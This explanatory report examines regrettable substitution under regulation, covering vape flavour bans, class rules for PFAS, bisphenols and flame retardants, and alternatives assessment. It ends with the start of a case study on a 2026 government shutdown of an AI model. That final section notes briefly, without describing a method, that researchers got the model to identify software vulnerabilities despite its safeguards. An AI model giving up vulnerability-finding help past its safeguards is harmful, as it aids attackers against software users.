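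Teenagers quickly moved to disposables. *e-Cigarette Tobacco Flavors, Public Health, and Toxicity* (2024) reports CDC figures on the share of e-cigarette units sold:

| Type of e-cigarette | February 2020 | July 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilled cartridges | 70% | 50.3% |
| Disposables | 29.9% | 49.6% |

The exemption gave disposables an advantage, but it may not explain all of their growth. They also became popular in Britain, which had no such limit on cartridges, and they were cheap and easy to use.

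Many of the new disposables were imports that the FDA had never authorised. Some manufacturers also switched to synthetic nicotine, because the law then covered only nicotine from tobacco. Congress extended the law to synthetic nicotine in March 2022, and any synthetic product without authorisation was supposed to leave the market after 13 July. Many stayed on sale, because the FDA found it much harder to clear them from thousands of shops than to refuse an application.

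The policy therefore moved use from a few large brands, whose makers were applying for authorisation and submitting evidence, to products regulators knew very little about. Unlike the switch to cigarettes, this was clearly a shift to less-studied products.

### The law since 2025

The FDA refused more than a million flavoured products, and in April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously backed the agency, according to HealthDay's *FDA Authorizes Fruit-Flavored Vapes for Adults* (2026). Before it authorised fruit-flavoured vapes in 2026, the FDA had authorised only tobacco and menthol flavours. Because sweeter flavours appeal to children, it expected companies selling them to prove that they helped adult smokers more than tobacco flavour did.

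On 5 May 2026 the FDA changed course, announcing that it had authorised four Glas products, including mango and blueberry (FDA, 2026). This brought the number of e-cigarettes that companies can lawfully sell in the United States to 45. The Glas devices work only if users verify their age with a government ID and connect the device to their phone. In draft guidance that March, the FDA had noted a lack of real-world experience with such locks.

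National Law Review's *FDA Authorizes Glas Flavored ENDS Products, Opening an Age-Gating Pathway for Flavors* (2026) describes a Glas trial that assigned 400 smokers who had no intention of quitting to different e-cigarettes for three months. Of those given Glas's tobacco or menthol flavours, 21% stopped smoking, compared with 13% of those given its fruit flavours. Perrone reported that the FDA acknowledged in a memo that fruit flavours had shown no significant advantage, but wrote that they didn't need one because young people were unlikely to use the product.

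The trial is also relevant to flavour bans, because removing fruit flavours would do little harm to people who still smoke if those flavours don't help them quit. But it tested smokers who were new to the product, so it doesn't show how former smokers who already like mango would respond to losing it. With about 100 people in each group, the difference between 21% and 13% could also be due to chance.

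Enforcement has loosened as well. AP's *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026) reports that in May the FDA posted guidelines that could allow more unauthorised e-cigarettes onto the market, which senior officials in its tobacco centre hadn't expected. In August an appeals court overturned refusals covering more than 1.2 million flavoured products, holding that the FDA had unlawfully imposed a standard that amounted to a "de facto ban", according to *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule* (Anderson, 2026) in Clearing the Air, a news site with an advocacy section. The ruling doesn't itself authorise the products, so it is unclear how many will become legal.

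### Did the bans increase total harm?

State bans clearly reduced sales of flavoured vapes, and some use shifted to tobacco-flavoured vapes. Some probably shifted to cigarettes too, at least among young adults, though how much is uncertain. Cigarettes are far better studied than vapes and almost certainly more harmful.

The central estimates by Friedman, Pesko and Whitacre imply 61 more daily smokers for every 100 fewer daily vapers. On average, experts would equate the harm to 100 vapers with the harm to 37 smokers, and the median estimate is 25 smokers. By either figure, total harm among 18- to 29-year-olds would rise. If vaping fell by the most that the margins of error allow and smoking rose by the least, there would be only 20 more smokers per 100 fewer vapers, and the bans would have reduced harm. That combination is unlikely, but a bias like the one in the comparison of unequal starting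 levels could have the same effect.

The net effect of the bans also depends heavily on how long the extra smoking lasts. People who quit before 35 live about as long as those who never smoked, so if the bans only delay quitting by a few years, the harm is much smaller than the number of extra smokers suggests. The benefit of preventing vaping is also smaller if most young vapers would have stopped anyway. Surveys of different people each year can't be used to settle either point, and none of these studies has followed the same young adults long enough to do so.

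Overall youth vaping fell after the federal limits on cartridges, even as disposables took over. About 27.5% of American high-school students vaped in 2019, compared with 7.8% in 2024. Nobody knows whether disposables are more harmful than cartridges, but they would have to do about 3.5 times as much harm per user to cancel out that fall. The limits can't account for all of the fall, because the federal government also raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21 in December 2019 and the pandemic closed schools soon afterwards.

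## Regulating chemicals as a class

The FDA's 2020 policy covered flavoured e-cigarette cartridges but not disposables, and teenagers switched to disposables. Chemical regulators have often had the same problem, because manufacturers tend to replace a restricted substance with the most similar legal one. Class-based regulation is meant to prevent this by applying one rule to a group of related chemicals. Officials must then decide which chemicals belong in the group, and every method of deciding misclassifies some.

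### Four ways to draw a class

The simplest method is to group chemicals by structure. A chemist can tell from the formula alone whether a substance belongs to the group, so the rule covers related chemicals that nobody has tested. But small differences in structure can matter a lot. If regulators had banned all alkylbenzene sulfonates in the 1960s, they would have removed the branched detergents that lasted in rivers, along with the linear ones that solved the problem.

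The size of a structural class also depends heavily on its definition. Chirsir and colleagues searched PubChem, a public database of chemical structures, for PFAS and found 6.6 million compounds that fit the OECD's definition, which requires only one fully fluorinated carbon atom of a certain type. Only about 222,000 contained at least two such carbons side by side.

Regulators can also group chemicals by what they break down into. The Stockholm Convention restricts PFOA together with compounds that degrade into it, and PubChem records 22 of these. This method can catch chemicals that seem harmless when tested alone. DecaBDE, a flame retardant related to PentaBDE, binds weakly to thyroid binding sites, but one of its breakdown products binds to them strongly. However, GenX, which replaced PFOA, doesn't break down into PFOA, so the group leaves it out.

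A third method is to group chemicals by a shared property, such as persistence. EU law now has a hazard class for substances that are persistent, mobile in water and toxic, and another for those that are very persistent and very mobile. Chirsir and colleagues cite an estimate that 259 of 13,405 chemicals registered under REACH, about 2%, meet the criteria for either class. The true share could be as high as 28%, because many of the chemicals lack data. A property class therefore leaves out untested chemicals, which brings back the scrutiny penalty.

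Grouping chemicals by mode of action, the way they affect the body, can also miss substitutes, and it can put chemicals of very different toxicity in the same class. A rule on every insecticide that acts on the same nerve receptor as neonicotinoids would have covered sulfoxaflor from the start. It would also have covered thiacloprid, which is thousands of times less deadly to honeybees than clothianidin, but not the pyrethroids that most English growers turned to.

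### The Montreal Protocol's staged class

The Montreal Protocol groups chemicals by their ability to damage the ozone layer. In 1987 it limited only a few CFCs and halons (bromine-containing gases used in fire extinguishers). Governments then added more groups by amendment, including hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) in 1992 and, because of their effect on the climate, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) in 2016. The treaty now controls more than 100 ozone-depleting substances.

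The table compares one common gas from each generation. The ozone values come from the treaty, and the warming values come from the 2013 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

| Gas | Ozone damage per kilogram (CFC-12 = 1) | Warming per kilogram over 100 years (carbon dioxide = 1) | Share that becomes trifluoroacetic acid |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 1 | 10,200 | None |
| HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 1,760 | None |
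| HFC-134a | 0 | 1,300 | 7–20% |
| HFO-1234yf | 0 | Less than 1 | Nearly all |

Every replacement had a fault, but each did less damage to the ozone layer and the climate than the gas before it, or at least no more. Together, the replacements greatly reduced the harms that scientists can measure. Chirsir and colleagues report that EU consumption of ozone-depleting substances had fallen to 0.36% of its 1986 level by 2021. The United Nations' *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) projects that the ozone layer will return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world, and by about 2066 over Antarctica. The growing concern is trifluoroacetic acid, whose effects on health are poorly understood.

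If the 1987 Montreal Protocol had banned all fluorinated gases, it would have prevented the trifluoroacetic acid pollution that some replacement gases cause. But fewer governments would probably have signed it, since the alternatives for refrigerators were often flammable or toxic. Governments could restrict the gases in stages because chemists can estimate a gas's effect on ozone and warming from laboratory measurements before it is widely used. Regulators can't predict most long-term health effects this way, so they would take much longer to correct mistakes if they restricted flame retardants or bisphenols in stages.

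### The petition on organohalogen flame retardants

Arlene Blum, who had warned about brominated tris in 1977, later founded the Green Science Policy Institute, a research and campaign group. In 2015 the institute joined medical, firefighters' and consumer groups in petitioning the CPSC to ban additive halogenated retardants, known as organohalogens, in furniture, children's products, mattresses and electronics casings. The Consumer Federation of America (2015), one of the petitioners, argued that manufacturers would otherwise keep replacing each retardant with others that "are not well studied".

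The CPSC granted the petition in 2017, which committed it to starting work on a rule. It also published guidance warning against organohalogen flame retardants as a class, and asked the National Academies how to assess their hazards. The resulting report, *A Class Approach to Hazard Assessment of Organohalogen Flame Retardants* (2019), rejected treating them as a single class. It instead identified 14 subclasses, covering 161 chemicals, based on structure, physical and chemical properties, and predicted biological activity. Scientists could then predict an untested chemical's hazards from the results for similar ones, a method called read-across.

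Both sides could cite the National Academies report in their support. The Academies' press release led with the finding that the chemicals can't be assessed as one class. The Green Science Policy Institute's *CPSC Flame Retardant Petition* presents the report as endorsing class-based regulation, and quotes its view that a class approach is the "only possible practical approach" for so many chemicals. The report does support grouping the chemicals, but in much smaller groups than the single class the petitioners wanted.

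The difference would have mattered in the cases described earlier. Brominated and chlorinated tris are both organophosphates, so a rule on that subclass would have prevented the swap in children's pyjamas. A rule on PentaBDE's subclass, the diphenyl ethers, would not have covered either of its main replacements in couches, because chlorinated tris is an organophosphate and the brominated ingredients of Firemaster 550 are in a group of phthalates and similar compounds.

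The petition has not yet led to a ban. According to CPSC's *Organohalogen Flame Retardant Chemicals Assessment*, contractors were still drafting approaches to class-based risk assessment in October 2024. President Trump removed three commissioners in May 2025 and a fourth resigned that August, leaving the commission with one member, as Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls And Recent Enforcement Actions* describes. CPSC announced that two new commissioners restored its quorum in September 2026, but the petition still seems to be at the assessment stage, more than 11 years after the groups filed it.

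The EPA is still assessing flame retardants individually. In June 2026 it published a draft evaluation of TBBPA. TBBPA is BPA with four bromine atoms added, so it could belong to both a class of bisphenols and a class of flame retardants. In the draft, the agency found unreasonable risks to workers and the environment but not to consumers, according to National Law Review's *EPA Draft Risk Evaluation for TBBPA Identifies Unreasonable Risk to Workers* (2026). The agency also plans separate rules for HBCD, another brominated retardant, and for TCEP, a close relative of chlorinated tris.

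### Hazardous bisphenols in food packaging

After BPS replaced BPA in receipts, the campaign group CHEM Trust called for a restriction on bisphenols as a group. CHEM Trust cited a German Environment Agency study that found almost all the BPA alternatives tested could have hormone-disrupting properties (Food Packaging Forum, 2020).

The European Commission has partly adopted class-based regulation for food packaging. Regulation 2024/3190, adopted in December 2024, bans BPA in food-contact plastics, can coatings, inks and adhesives, with a few exemptions. Most products had to comply by July 2026, but some, including cans for fruit, vegetables and fish, have until January 2028. The rule also restricts other "hazardous bisphenols", which are those in the highest EU hazard categories for causing cancer, mutations, reproductive harm or hormone disruption.

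The rule covers BPS because the EU has classified it as toxic to reproduction. BPF, which is about as potent as BPA in cell tests, had no such classification when the Commission adopted the rule. Chirsir and colleagues report that ECHA, the EU's chemicals agency, had recommended restricting more than 30 bisphenols, so the rule covers only some of those that concern the agency.

Because the ban is linked to classification, it extends to another bisphenol as soon as officials classify that chemical, without a new law. But classification requires evidence that often takes years to gather, so a can maker still has a reason to choose a bisphenol that nobody has studied enough to classify.

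### The proposed EU restriction on PFAS

The proposed PFAS restriction would cover substances without requiring evidence of harm for each one. Authorities in Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden submitted the proposal in January 2023. It would restrict the manufacture, sale and use of more than 10,000 substances that fit the OECD definition of PFAS, except for a few subgroups that the five countries judged fully degradable.

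Two committees at ECHA have evaluated the proposed PFAS restriction. The Committee for Risk Assessment (RAC) finished its evaluation in March 2026. It treated PFAS as having no reliably safe level of exposure, because they accumulate in the environment and are extremely hard to remove, and it used emissions as a measure of risk. According to Mondaq's *ECHA Committees Advance Broad PFAS Restriction Under REACH* (2026), RAC estimated that a comprehensive restriction could cut emissions by about 96% over 30 years. This estimate does not measure how much illness the restriction would prevent.

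Greenberg Traurig's *EU-Wide PFAS Restrictions Move Forward Under REACH* (2026) reports that the Committee for Socio-Economic Analysis (SEAC), which compared costs and benefits, adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026. It supported a ban on the whole group with exemptions for particular uses. The usual deadline would be 18 months after the restriction takes effect, and some uses would be exempt for a further five or 12 years.

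The committees disagree most about these exemptions. White & Case's *Europe's PFAS restriction proposal is moving forward* (2026) explains that RAC accepted some general exemptions, such as for spare parts, but of the many exemptions for specific uses, it supported only those for protective equipment. SEAC thought more exemptions would be needed than anyone had yet listed, but lacked the data to specify them. It also called the periods of five and 12 years rather arbitrary.

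The Commission must still draft the restriction, and the member states will then vote on it. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026), which carries an Agence France-Presse report, gives early 2027 as the expected date for the proposal and describes intense lobbying for exemptions. A legal opinion for the German industry federation, BDI (2026), argues that the committees broke the rules by declining to evaluate eight sectors that the five countries had added in 2025. If courts agreed, they could delay the restriction regardless of the scientific evidence.

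### One class of PFAS or many

*Scientific Basis for Managing PFAS as a Chemical Class* (2020), by Kwiatkowski, Andrews and colleagues, makes the fullest scientific case for regulating PFAS as a single class. All PFAS either persist in the environment or break down into other PFAS that do, so exposure grows as long as people keep using them. Most of the few that scientists have studied well have turned out to be harmful. Testing thousands of them one at a time would take far too long, and restricting them one at a time has already led manufacturers to replace PFOA with GenX.

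Opponents reply that the chemicals in a class differ too much. *Grouping of PFAS for human health risk assessment* (Anderson, Brecher and colleagues, 2022) reports the views of a panel, which agreed that scientists should not group all PFAS together when assessing health risks and that persistence alone does not justify a group. Most panelists also thought it wrong to assume that all PFAS are equally toxic. This fits the evidence on PFBS, which has consistently had a more lenient reference value than PFOS.

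Manufacturers make a narrower argument about fluoropolymers, the plastics in non-stick pans. In a 2018 review, Henry and colleagues, several of whom worked for the manufacturer W. L. Gore, argued that these molecules are too large to enter cells and too stable to break down in use. RAC accepted that there was little evidence of toxicity from the finished plastics, but included them because factories release other PFAS while making them, as happened on the Cape Fear River, and because waste can release PFAS too. This reasoning seems right for production, but it also supports strict limits on factory emissions, which might achieve much of the benefit without a ban.

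The two scientific positions are more compatible than they look. Jamie DeWitt, a toxicologist, co-wrote the paper by Kwiatkowski and colleagues and also served on Anderson's panel. The panel was asked how to estimate health risks, which requires distinguishing strong toxicants from weak ones. Kwiatkowski and colleagues asked how to manage chemicals that nobody can remove once they have spread. A regulator can reasonably restrict a group without believing that its members are equally toxic. The disagreement is over how much evidence of harm from some members justifies restricting the rest.

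### How a class rule changes *s* and *r*

A hypothetical example shows what that disagreement depends on. Chemicals A and B are close relatives, and people use 100 units of each. A does 10 points of harm per unit. Nobody has tested B, which may do 1 point or may be as bad as A. If regulators ban only A, users switch 90 units to B and give up the other 10. If regulators ban both, users switch 100 units to an unrelated product that does 4 points of harm per unit and give up the other 100.

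| Rule | Total harm if B does 1 point per unit | Total harm if B does 10 points per unit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,100 | 2,000 |
| Ban on A only | 190 | 1,900 |
| Ban on A and B | 400 | 400 |

The class ban lowers *s*, the share of use that moves to a substitute, from 0.9 to 0.5, because changing the material or the design is harder than swapping one molecule for a related one. The substitute's relative harm, *r*, also changes, from an unknown value between 0.1 and 1 to a value of 0.4.

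If B is nearly harmless, the class ban is the worse choice because it removes a good substitute. With *p* as the probability that B is as bad as A, the class ban gives less expected harm when

*190 × (1 − p) + 1,900 × p > 400*

which is true when *p* is above about 12%. For close relatives of a chemical known to be harmful, many toxicologists would put the probability well above that. For a fluoropolymer compared with PFOA, it could be lower.

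This calculation leaves out the benefits people lose. The class ban ends 100 units of use, compared with 10 for the ban on A. If each lost unit was worth 1 point to its users, the threshold rises from 12% to about 18%, and it rises further for uses people value more.

Class rules also affect whether companies test their products. If the maker of a substitute can win an exemption by proving it safe, the company has a strong reason to test it. If no exemption is possible, testing can't change how the substitute is regulated, so the company has no reason to pay for it. In the PFAS case, both committees refused to exclude the subgroups that the five countries considered degradable, saying there was too little evidence. This puts the burden of proof on manufacturers, but it will encourage testing only if they believe good evidence would change the result.

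### Essential use

The concept of essential use is meant to limit the benefits lost when regulators restrict a class of chemicals, without requiring them to determine how toxic each one is. It comes from the Montreal Protocol, whose members agreed in 1992 that a use is essential if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and has no feasible and acceptable alternative. On this basis, they let companies keep making CFCs for asthma inhalers while developing replacements.

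Cousins, Goldenman and colleagues applied the concept of essential use to PFAS in *The concept of essential use for determining when uses of PFASs can be phased out* (2019). They sorted uses into three categories. Non-essential uses, such as ski wax, could end at once. Substitutable uses, such as most firefighting foam, serve an important function that another product can also serve. Essential uses, such as some medical devices, could continue until somebody finds an alternative. Cousins was also on Anderson's panel, so he too could reject treating PFAS as a single class when estimating risk and still support phasing out most uses. In April 2024 the European Commission published general criteria for applying the concept in EU law.

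The concept is useful because officials can often judge whether people need a product much faster than scientists can measure its toxicity. The decisions are still political, though, because industries will describe their own products as critical. The European pharmaceutical federation has warned that companies will move production abroad unless medicines get lasting exemptions.

SEAC instead asks whether the costs of banning a use would exceed the benefits, and doesn't accept the lack of an alternative as sufficient reason for an exemption. A profitable use that nobody needs could therefore pass SEAC's test but fail the essential-use test. For the eight sectors it did not evaluate in detail, which include military uses and printing, SEAC recommended a temporary exemption for every use. These sectors would therefore keep using PFAS for longer, while a sector that the committees did evaluate,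 such as cosmetics, could face a ban sooner.

### The edge of the class

A class rule makes it harder to switch to a closely related chemical, so companies that switch will tend to choose one just outside the class definition. Chirsir and colleagues describe this happening with persistent chemicals. Regulators in Europe and the United States concentrated on substances that build up in the body, which encouraged companies to make ones that dissolve more easily in water, such as GenX and PFBS.

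The same could happen with flame retardants. A ban on all organohalogens would still allow organophosphate mixtures without bromine or chlorine, which were already in some of the newer couches that Stapleton and colleagues tested. Where a fire test still requires an additive, *s* would stay high and use would move to those mixtures, whose hazards scientists understand poorly.

The harm from a product outside the class is also harder to predict. A close relative is likely to resemble the original, so *r* is often near 1, but an unrelated material could be nearly harmless or much worse. In the example above, if the outside product did 20 points of harm per unit, banning both chemicals would leave 2,000 points of harm, which is no better than having no rule, even if B is as bad as A. A wider class makes this less likely because it covers more possible substitutes, but it also bans more harmless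 chemicals.

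## Assessing the alternatives before restricting a product

Even a rule that covers a wide class of products can't stop companies from moving to a worse product outside that class. An alternatives assessment is a structured comparison of possible replacements, done before a company or government gives up a hazardous product. It should catch a bad substitute while there is still time to choose another. Jacobs and colleagues compared 20 published frameworks for these assessments and found that most don't commit assessors to a fixed method.

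### The steps of an assessment

Assessors first define the function, or the job that the hazardous product does. For example, foam makers used PentaBDE so that couches could pass California's fire test. An assessor who describes this job as "a flame retardant for foam" will find only other flame retardants. If the job is "furniture that resists fire", the options also include barrier fabrics between the cover and the foam, or chairs with no filling. Weis also argues for starting from function because it brings in options that aren't chemicals. Three of the frameworks also have assessors consider whether anyone needs the function at all.

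The next step is to list the options, including redesign and doing without. Being on the list does not mean an option has passed a safety test. When the EPA later profiled 29 alternatives to DecaBDE, it explained that it did not select them on the basis that they would be safer.

Assessors then screen each option for hazards. Of the 20 frameworks, 18 include cancer and reproductive harm, and 13 include persistence in the environment. Next, they assess exposure, which they usually infer from a chemical's physical properties because they have no measurements. In 2005, for example, EPA staff assumed that people could inhale a flame retardant from their furniture if its vapour pressure was above a millionth of a millimetre of mercury and it was not chemically bound to the foam.

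Performance and cost narrow the list further. Melamine works in some foams, but only at 30 to 40% of the weight of the polyol, one of the foam's main ingredients. It is also a solid, and most American plants had equipment built for liquids. Some requirements matter less than they seem to. PentaBDE allowed manufacturers to make snow-white foam, which became the industry standard, whereas chlorinated tris could discolour it. Slight discolouration doesn't make foam less fire-resistant, and the cover hides it. The EPA pointed out that manufacturers would have more retardants to choose from if buyers accepted off-white foam.

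In the last step, assessors choose an alternative. They can apply the criteria in sequence and drop any option that fails one, or consider all the criteria together, so that a good score on cost can offset a poor one on toxicity. The two methods can lead to different choices from the same evidence. Jacobs and colleagues found that almost half of the frameworks include no guidance on resolving such trade-offs.

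### How scoring a data gap changes the winner

The US National Toxicology Program has run two-year animal cancer studies on only about 600 of the tens of thousands of chemicals in use, so almost any comparison of alternatives will have missing data. The hypothetical comparison below scores each hazard as 1 (low), 2 (moderate) or 3 (high), and the product with the lower total is the preferred choice.

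| Hazard | Retardant A, fully tested | Retardant B, half tested |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 2 | No data |
| Harm to reproduction or development | 2 | 2 |
| Harm to nerves | 1 | No data |
| Harm to aquatic life | 2 | 1 |
| **Total if a gap counts as low** | 7 | 5 |
| **Total if a gap counts as moderate** | 7 | 7 |
| **Total if a gap counts as high** | 7 | 9 |

If *g* is the score for a gap, B's total is *3 + 2g*, so B wins whenever *g* is below 2. The chemicals themselves do not change between the last three rows.

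It is better to estimate *g* from similar chemicals that scientists have tested. Suppose half of those are low hazards, 30% moderate and 20% high. The average is 1.7, which gives B a total of 6.4 and makes it narrowly the better choice. A cancer study on B would change that choice only if it found a high hazard, which has a one-in-five chance. The assessor can weigh that chance against the study's cost and duration.

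Adding an option without a retardant can solve the problem. A barrier fabric that scored low on all four hazards would total 4 and rank better than both chemicals, however the assessor scored the data gaps. But barriers can have data gaps too, because manufacturers treat the cheapest ones with chemicals, mainly boric acid, and the EPA did not assess those treatments in 2005.

### Where the frameworks disagree

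Very few of the 20 frameworks include guidance on missing hazard data, and that guidance varies. Under GreenScreen, a scoring method from the campaign group Clean Production Action, assessors record each data gap, which often lowers the chemical's overall grade. German workplace rules from 2008 also count missing data against a substance. The EPA and ECHA instead fill gaps with predictions based on the chemical's structure. The National Research Council's 2014 framework recommends rapid automated laboratory tests.

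Penalizing a substitute for missing data gives manufacturers a reason to test it, as the EPA's extra safety factor for missing studies does. Filling the gap with a predicted hazard gives them less reason to test, particularly if the prediction is already low. But a penalty can also rule out a good substitute merely because it is new. Huber makes this complaint about licensing. A penalty makes most sense when the missing study is affordable and concerns a serious harm that the original product causes.

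Lu, Chen and Gao (2026), in *Chemical Alternatives Assessment*, credit the 2014 framework with the first systematic method for handling data gaps. That may be true of the full method, but the German penalty for data gaps dates from 2008.

The frameworks also differ on exposure. Jacobs and colleagues found that 18 of them address it, but only seven make it a separate step. The EPA's Design for the Environment programme and several others choose substitutes mainly by hazard. The argument is that a substitute used in the same product in the same way will reach people in about the same amounts, so a less hazardous chemical means less risk.

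As the earlier cases show, the assumption that a substitute will lead to similar exposure often fails. BPS replaced BPA in the same receipts, yet a much larger share of a swallowed dose of BPS probably reaches the blood. Couch makers used about twice as much chlorinated tris as PentaBDE. But waiting for full exposure data would rule out most new substitutes. The 2014 framework offers a sensible compromise, in which assessors use physical properties and the quantity needed to judge whether exposure will be similar, higher or lower, and do a detailed study only if it looks higher.

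Lu and colleagues go too far in describing the EPA programme as completely separate from exposure, in contrast to the guidance from ECHA and the UN Environment Programme. Jacobs and colleagues counted the EPA programme among the 18 because its assessors consider exposure when they look at a chemical's life cycle. The EPA's 2005 chart also listed possible routes of exposure for every chemical, but it did not estimate how much of any chemical people would absorb.

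### The EPA's 2005 screening of PentaBDE replacements

Great Lakes Chemical, which later became part of Chemtura, announced the PentaBDE phase-out in late 2003. The EPA then worked with furniture makers, chemical companies and campaign groups to compare replacements. According to the EPA's timeline, the group gathered information in the summer and autumn of 2004, saw a draft in January 2005 and published its comparison that September. By then, PentaBDE production had ended nearly nine months earlier and Firemaster 550 had been on sale for about two years.

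The EPA's *Furniture Flame Retardancy Partnership* (2005) covers 14 products, all put forward by chemical manufacturers. The EPA concentrated on drop-in replacements because new equipment would be expensive. It described barrier fabrics, graphite foam and surface treatments in a few pages but did not rate them. The main chart has no row for pentaBDE, the flame retardant being replaced, so a foam maker could not use the chart to see whether a replacement was safer.

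The EPA rated the four ingredients of Firemaster 550 separately and gave no overall rating. The chart below compares those ratings with the ones for chlorinated tris.

| Hazard | Two brominated ingredients | Isopropylated phosphates | Triphenyl phosphate | Chlorinated tris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Reproduction | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Moderate |
| Development | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Moderate |
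| Nervous system | Low | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Genetic damage | Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Aquatic life | High | High | High | Moderate |

The EPA listed no cancer study for any ingredient of Firemaster 550, so its apparent advantage over chlorinated tris on cancer may reflect a lack of testing. Chlorinated tris had been tested in a two-year rat study, in which the animals developed tumours of the liver, testes and adrenal glands. The EPA called the evidence on Firemaster 550's two brominated ingredients "uncertain" but still rated their cancer hazard low.

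The EPA defined a "low" rating as "No basis for concern identified", so a chemical could receive one because tests had raised no concern or because it had never been tested. The detailed profiles of the brominated ingredients have no entries for nerve damage or genetic damage, yet the chart rates both hazards as low. This is equivalent to scoring the missing data as 1 in the worked example.

Most of the other health ratings for the brominated ingredients were predictions. The only health test the EPA listed for either ingredient was a short-term poisoning test, in which the dose that killed half the rats was above 2,000 milligrams per kilogram. The agency based the moderate ratings on an unnamed "closely related compound", and its staff judged that the body would absorb little of either chemical. It printed estimated ratings in italics and warned that the work was not a full risk assessment.

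Measurements existed for the other two ingredients, though some were incomplete. An unfinished rat study of the isopropylated phosphates had already found reduced fertility at 100 milligrams per kilogram a day.

The predictions were partly right. The EPA flagged possible harm to development, and later animal studies linked the mixture to harm to the developing nervous system. The follow-up plan had the more serious mistake. Industry was to produce more data on hazards rated moderate or high, which left out hazards that had been rated low because nobody had studied them.

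Before the EPA published its chart in September 2005, the manufacturer announced in a statement carried by Furniture World that it had completed the phase-out. It said an EPA assessment had found the replacement to have a "favorable environmental profile". The chart rates all four of the replacement's ingredients as highly toxic to aquatic life.

Scoring the same products by another method gives different results. *Green Screen*, from the Toxics Use Reduction Institute in Massachusetts, compares the EPA's ratings with GreenScreen's and notes that they differ on persistence and on build-up in living things. In *Flame Retardants Used in Flexible Polyurethane Foam* (2015), the EPA revised its profiles from ten years earlier, using new data and stricter guidance on identifying hazards.

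### Laws that require an assessment

The EPA's project was voluntary. Several governments require some form of assessment, and their laws differ in who carries it out and what happens afterwards.

The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989 requires companies that use large amounts of listed chemicals to plan how they could use less, but doesn't require them to carry out the plan. The state also pays for expertise through the Toxics Use Reduction Institute, which in 2006 published a guide and assessed alternatives to five chemicals: lead, formaldehyde, perchloroethylene, hexavalent chromium and the plastic softener DEHP. Small firms, few of which have a toxicologist, can use this work instead of doing their own.

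Under California's Safer Consumer Products regulations of 2013, the state names one combination of product and chemical at a time. Manufacturers who want to keep selling it have to assess the alternatives, and the state then decides whether to restrict it. The process is thorough but slow by design, because each combination needs its own rule before any assessment begins. Jacobs and colleagues noted in 2015 that the state had yet to publish its guidance on how to do these assessments.

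Under REACH, the EU sets a "sunset date" after which nobody may use certain substances of very high concern without authorisation. Lu and colleagues explain that an applicant for authorisation must submit an analysis of alternatives. The applicant knows the process best, but because it wants to keep using the substance, it has an interest in finding every alternative unsuitable. ECHA's guidance excludes health benefits from the test of economic feasibility, so a substitute can count as unaffordable for the company even if it would prevent much illness. Regulators have to consider that benefit separately.

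In Washington State, the Department of Ecology must find that a safer alternative is feasible and available before it can restrict a chemical in a product. This prevents the state from forcing companies to switch to an unexamined substitute, but it also means a harmful product with no good alternative can stay on sale.

These laws have produced many assessments, but their number is little evidence of whether people ended up with safer products. Jacobs and colleagues called for research on how the assessments submitted under REACH had worked in practice, and on whether applying different frameworks to the same problem would lead to different choices of chemical. A useful study would follow substitutes chosen through an assessment for years and compare them with those that companies chose without one.

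### The objection that assessment causes delay

The main objection is that people continue to be harmed while experts compare alternatives. Companies that sell the old product can also prolong the process by disputing whether a substitute is feasible. Jacobs and colleagues support alternatives assessment, but warn that analysing any one part of it in too much depth "may lead to inaction".

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how bad the hasty choice would be. Suppose a product does one unit of harm a year and all its use moves to a substitute, so that *s* is 1. Without an assessment, companies choose one with relative harm *a*. An assessment takes *t* years and finds one with relative harm *b*. Over 20 years, waiting prevents more harm if

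*(20 − t) × (1 − b) > 20 × (1 − a)*

If the hasty substitute is 80% as harmful as the original and the assessed one 50%, waiting for the assessment causes less total harm than switching immediately, as long as it takes less than 12 years. If the figures are 30% and 20%, that is true only if it takes less than two and a half years. If the assessment recommends what companies would have chosen anyway, each year it takes only adds harm. The calculation also understates the harm of waiting when the original is as persistent as PFAS.

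Assessors can reduce the delay by matching the depth of the assessment to the decision. The Interstate Chemicals Clearinghouse, an association of American state and local governments, has a framework with levels ranging from a quick screening to a detailed study. Jacobs and colleagues argue that briefly considering every important kind of harm can be more useful than studying one exhaustively.

Governments can also restrict the old product on a fixed date and require the assessment before then, instead of making the restriction depend on the result. The objection about delay is much stronger against Washington's rule than against a fixed deadline. It has little force for PentaBDE. Researchers had found PBDEs building up in people in the 1990s, so a comparison of replacements could have started years before Great Lakes announced the phase-out, without delaying it.

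## Do AI users switch when a frontier model is restricted?

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June 2026, the American company Anthropic received a government order, and soon afterwards it shut off its AI model Claude Fable 5 for every customer. Users had no time for an alternatives assessment. Access returned on 1 July. The 19-day shutdown is probably the best evidence so far of what people do when a government takes away a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time).

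### Closed and open-weight models

Fable 5 is a closed model. Anthropic keeps its parameters, the numbers learned in training, on servers that Anthropic or a licensed host controls. Customers send text to those servers and get text back, so an order to Anthropic alone can cut off every user.

Anyone with enough computing power can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the parameters, and no government can recall the copies. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reports that the largest and most capable open model came from a Chinese developer in almost every month of 2026.

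Someone who loses access to a closed model can switch to an older model from the same company, a rival's closed model or an open-weight model, or stop using AI. Concerns about regrettable substitution are mostly about open-weight models, which may have had less safety testing.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June alongside Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. It gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Amazon researchers then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

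Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. The order required Anthropic to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Americans could in principle have kept access, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

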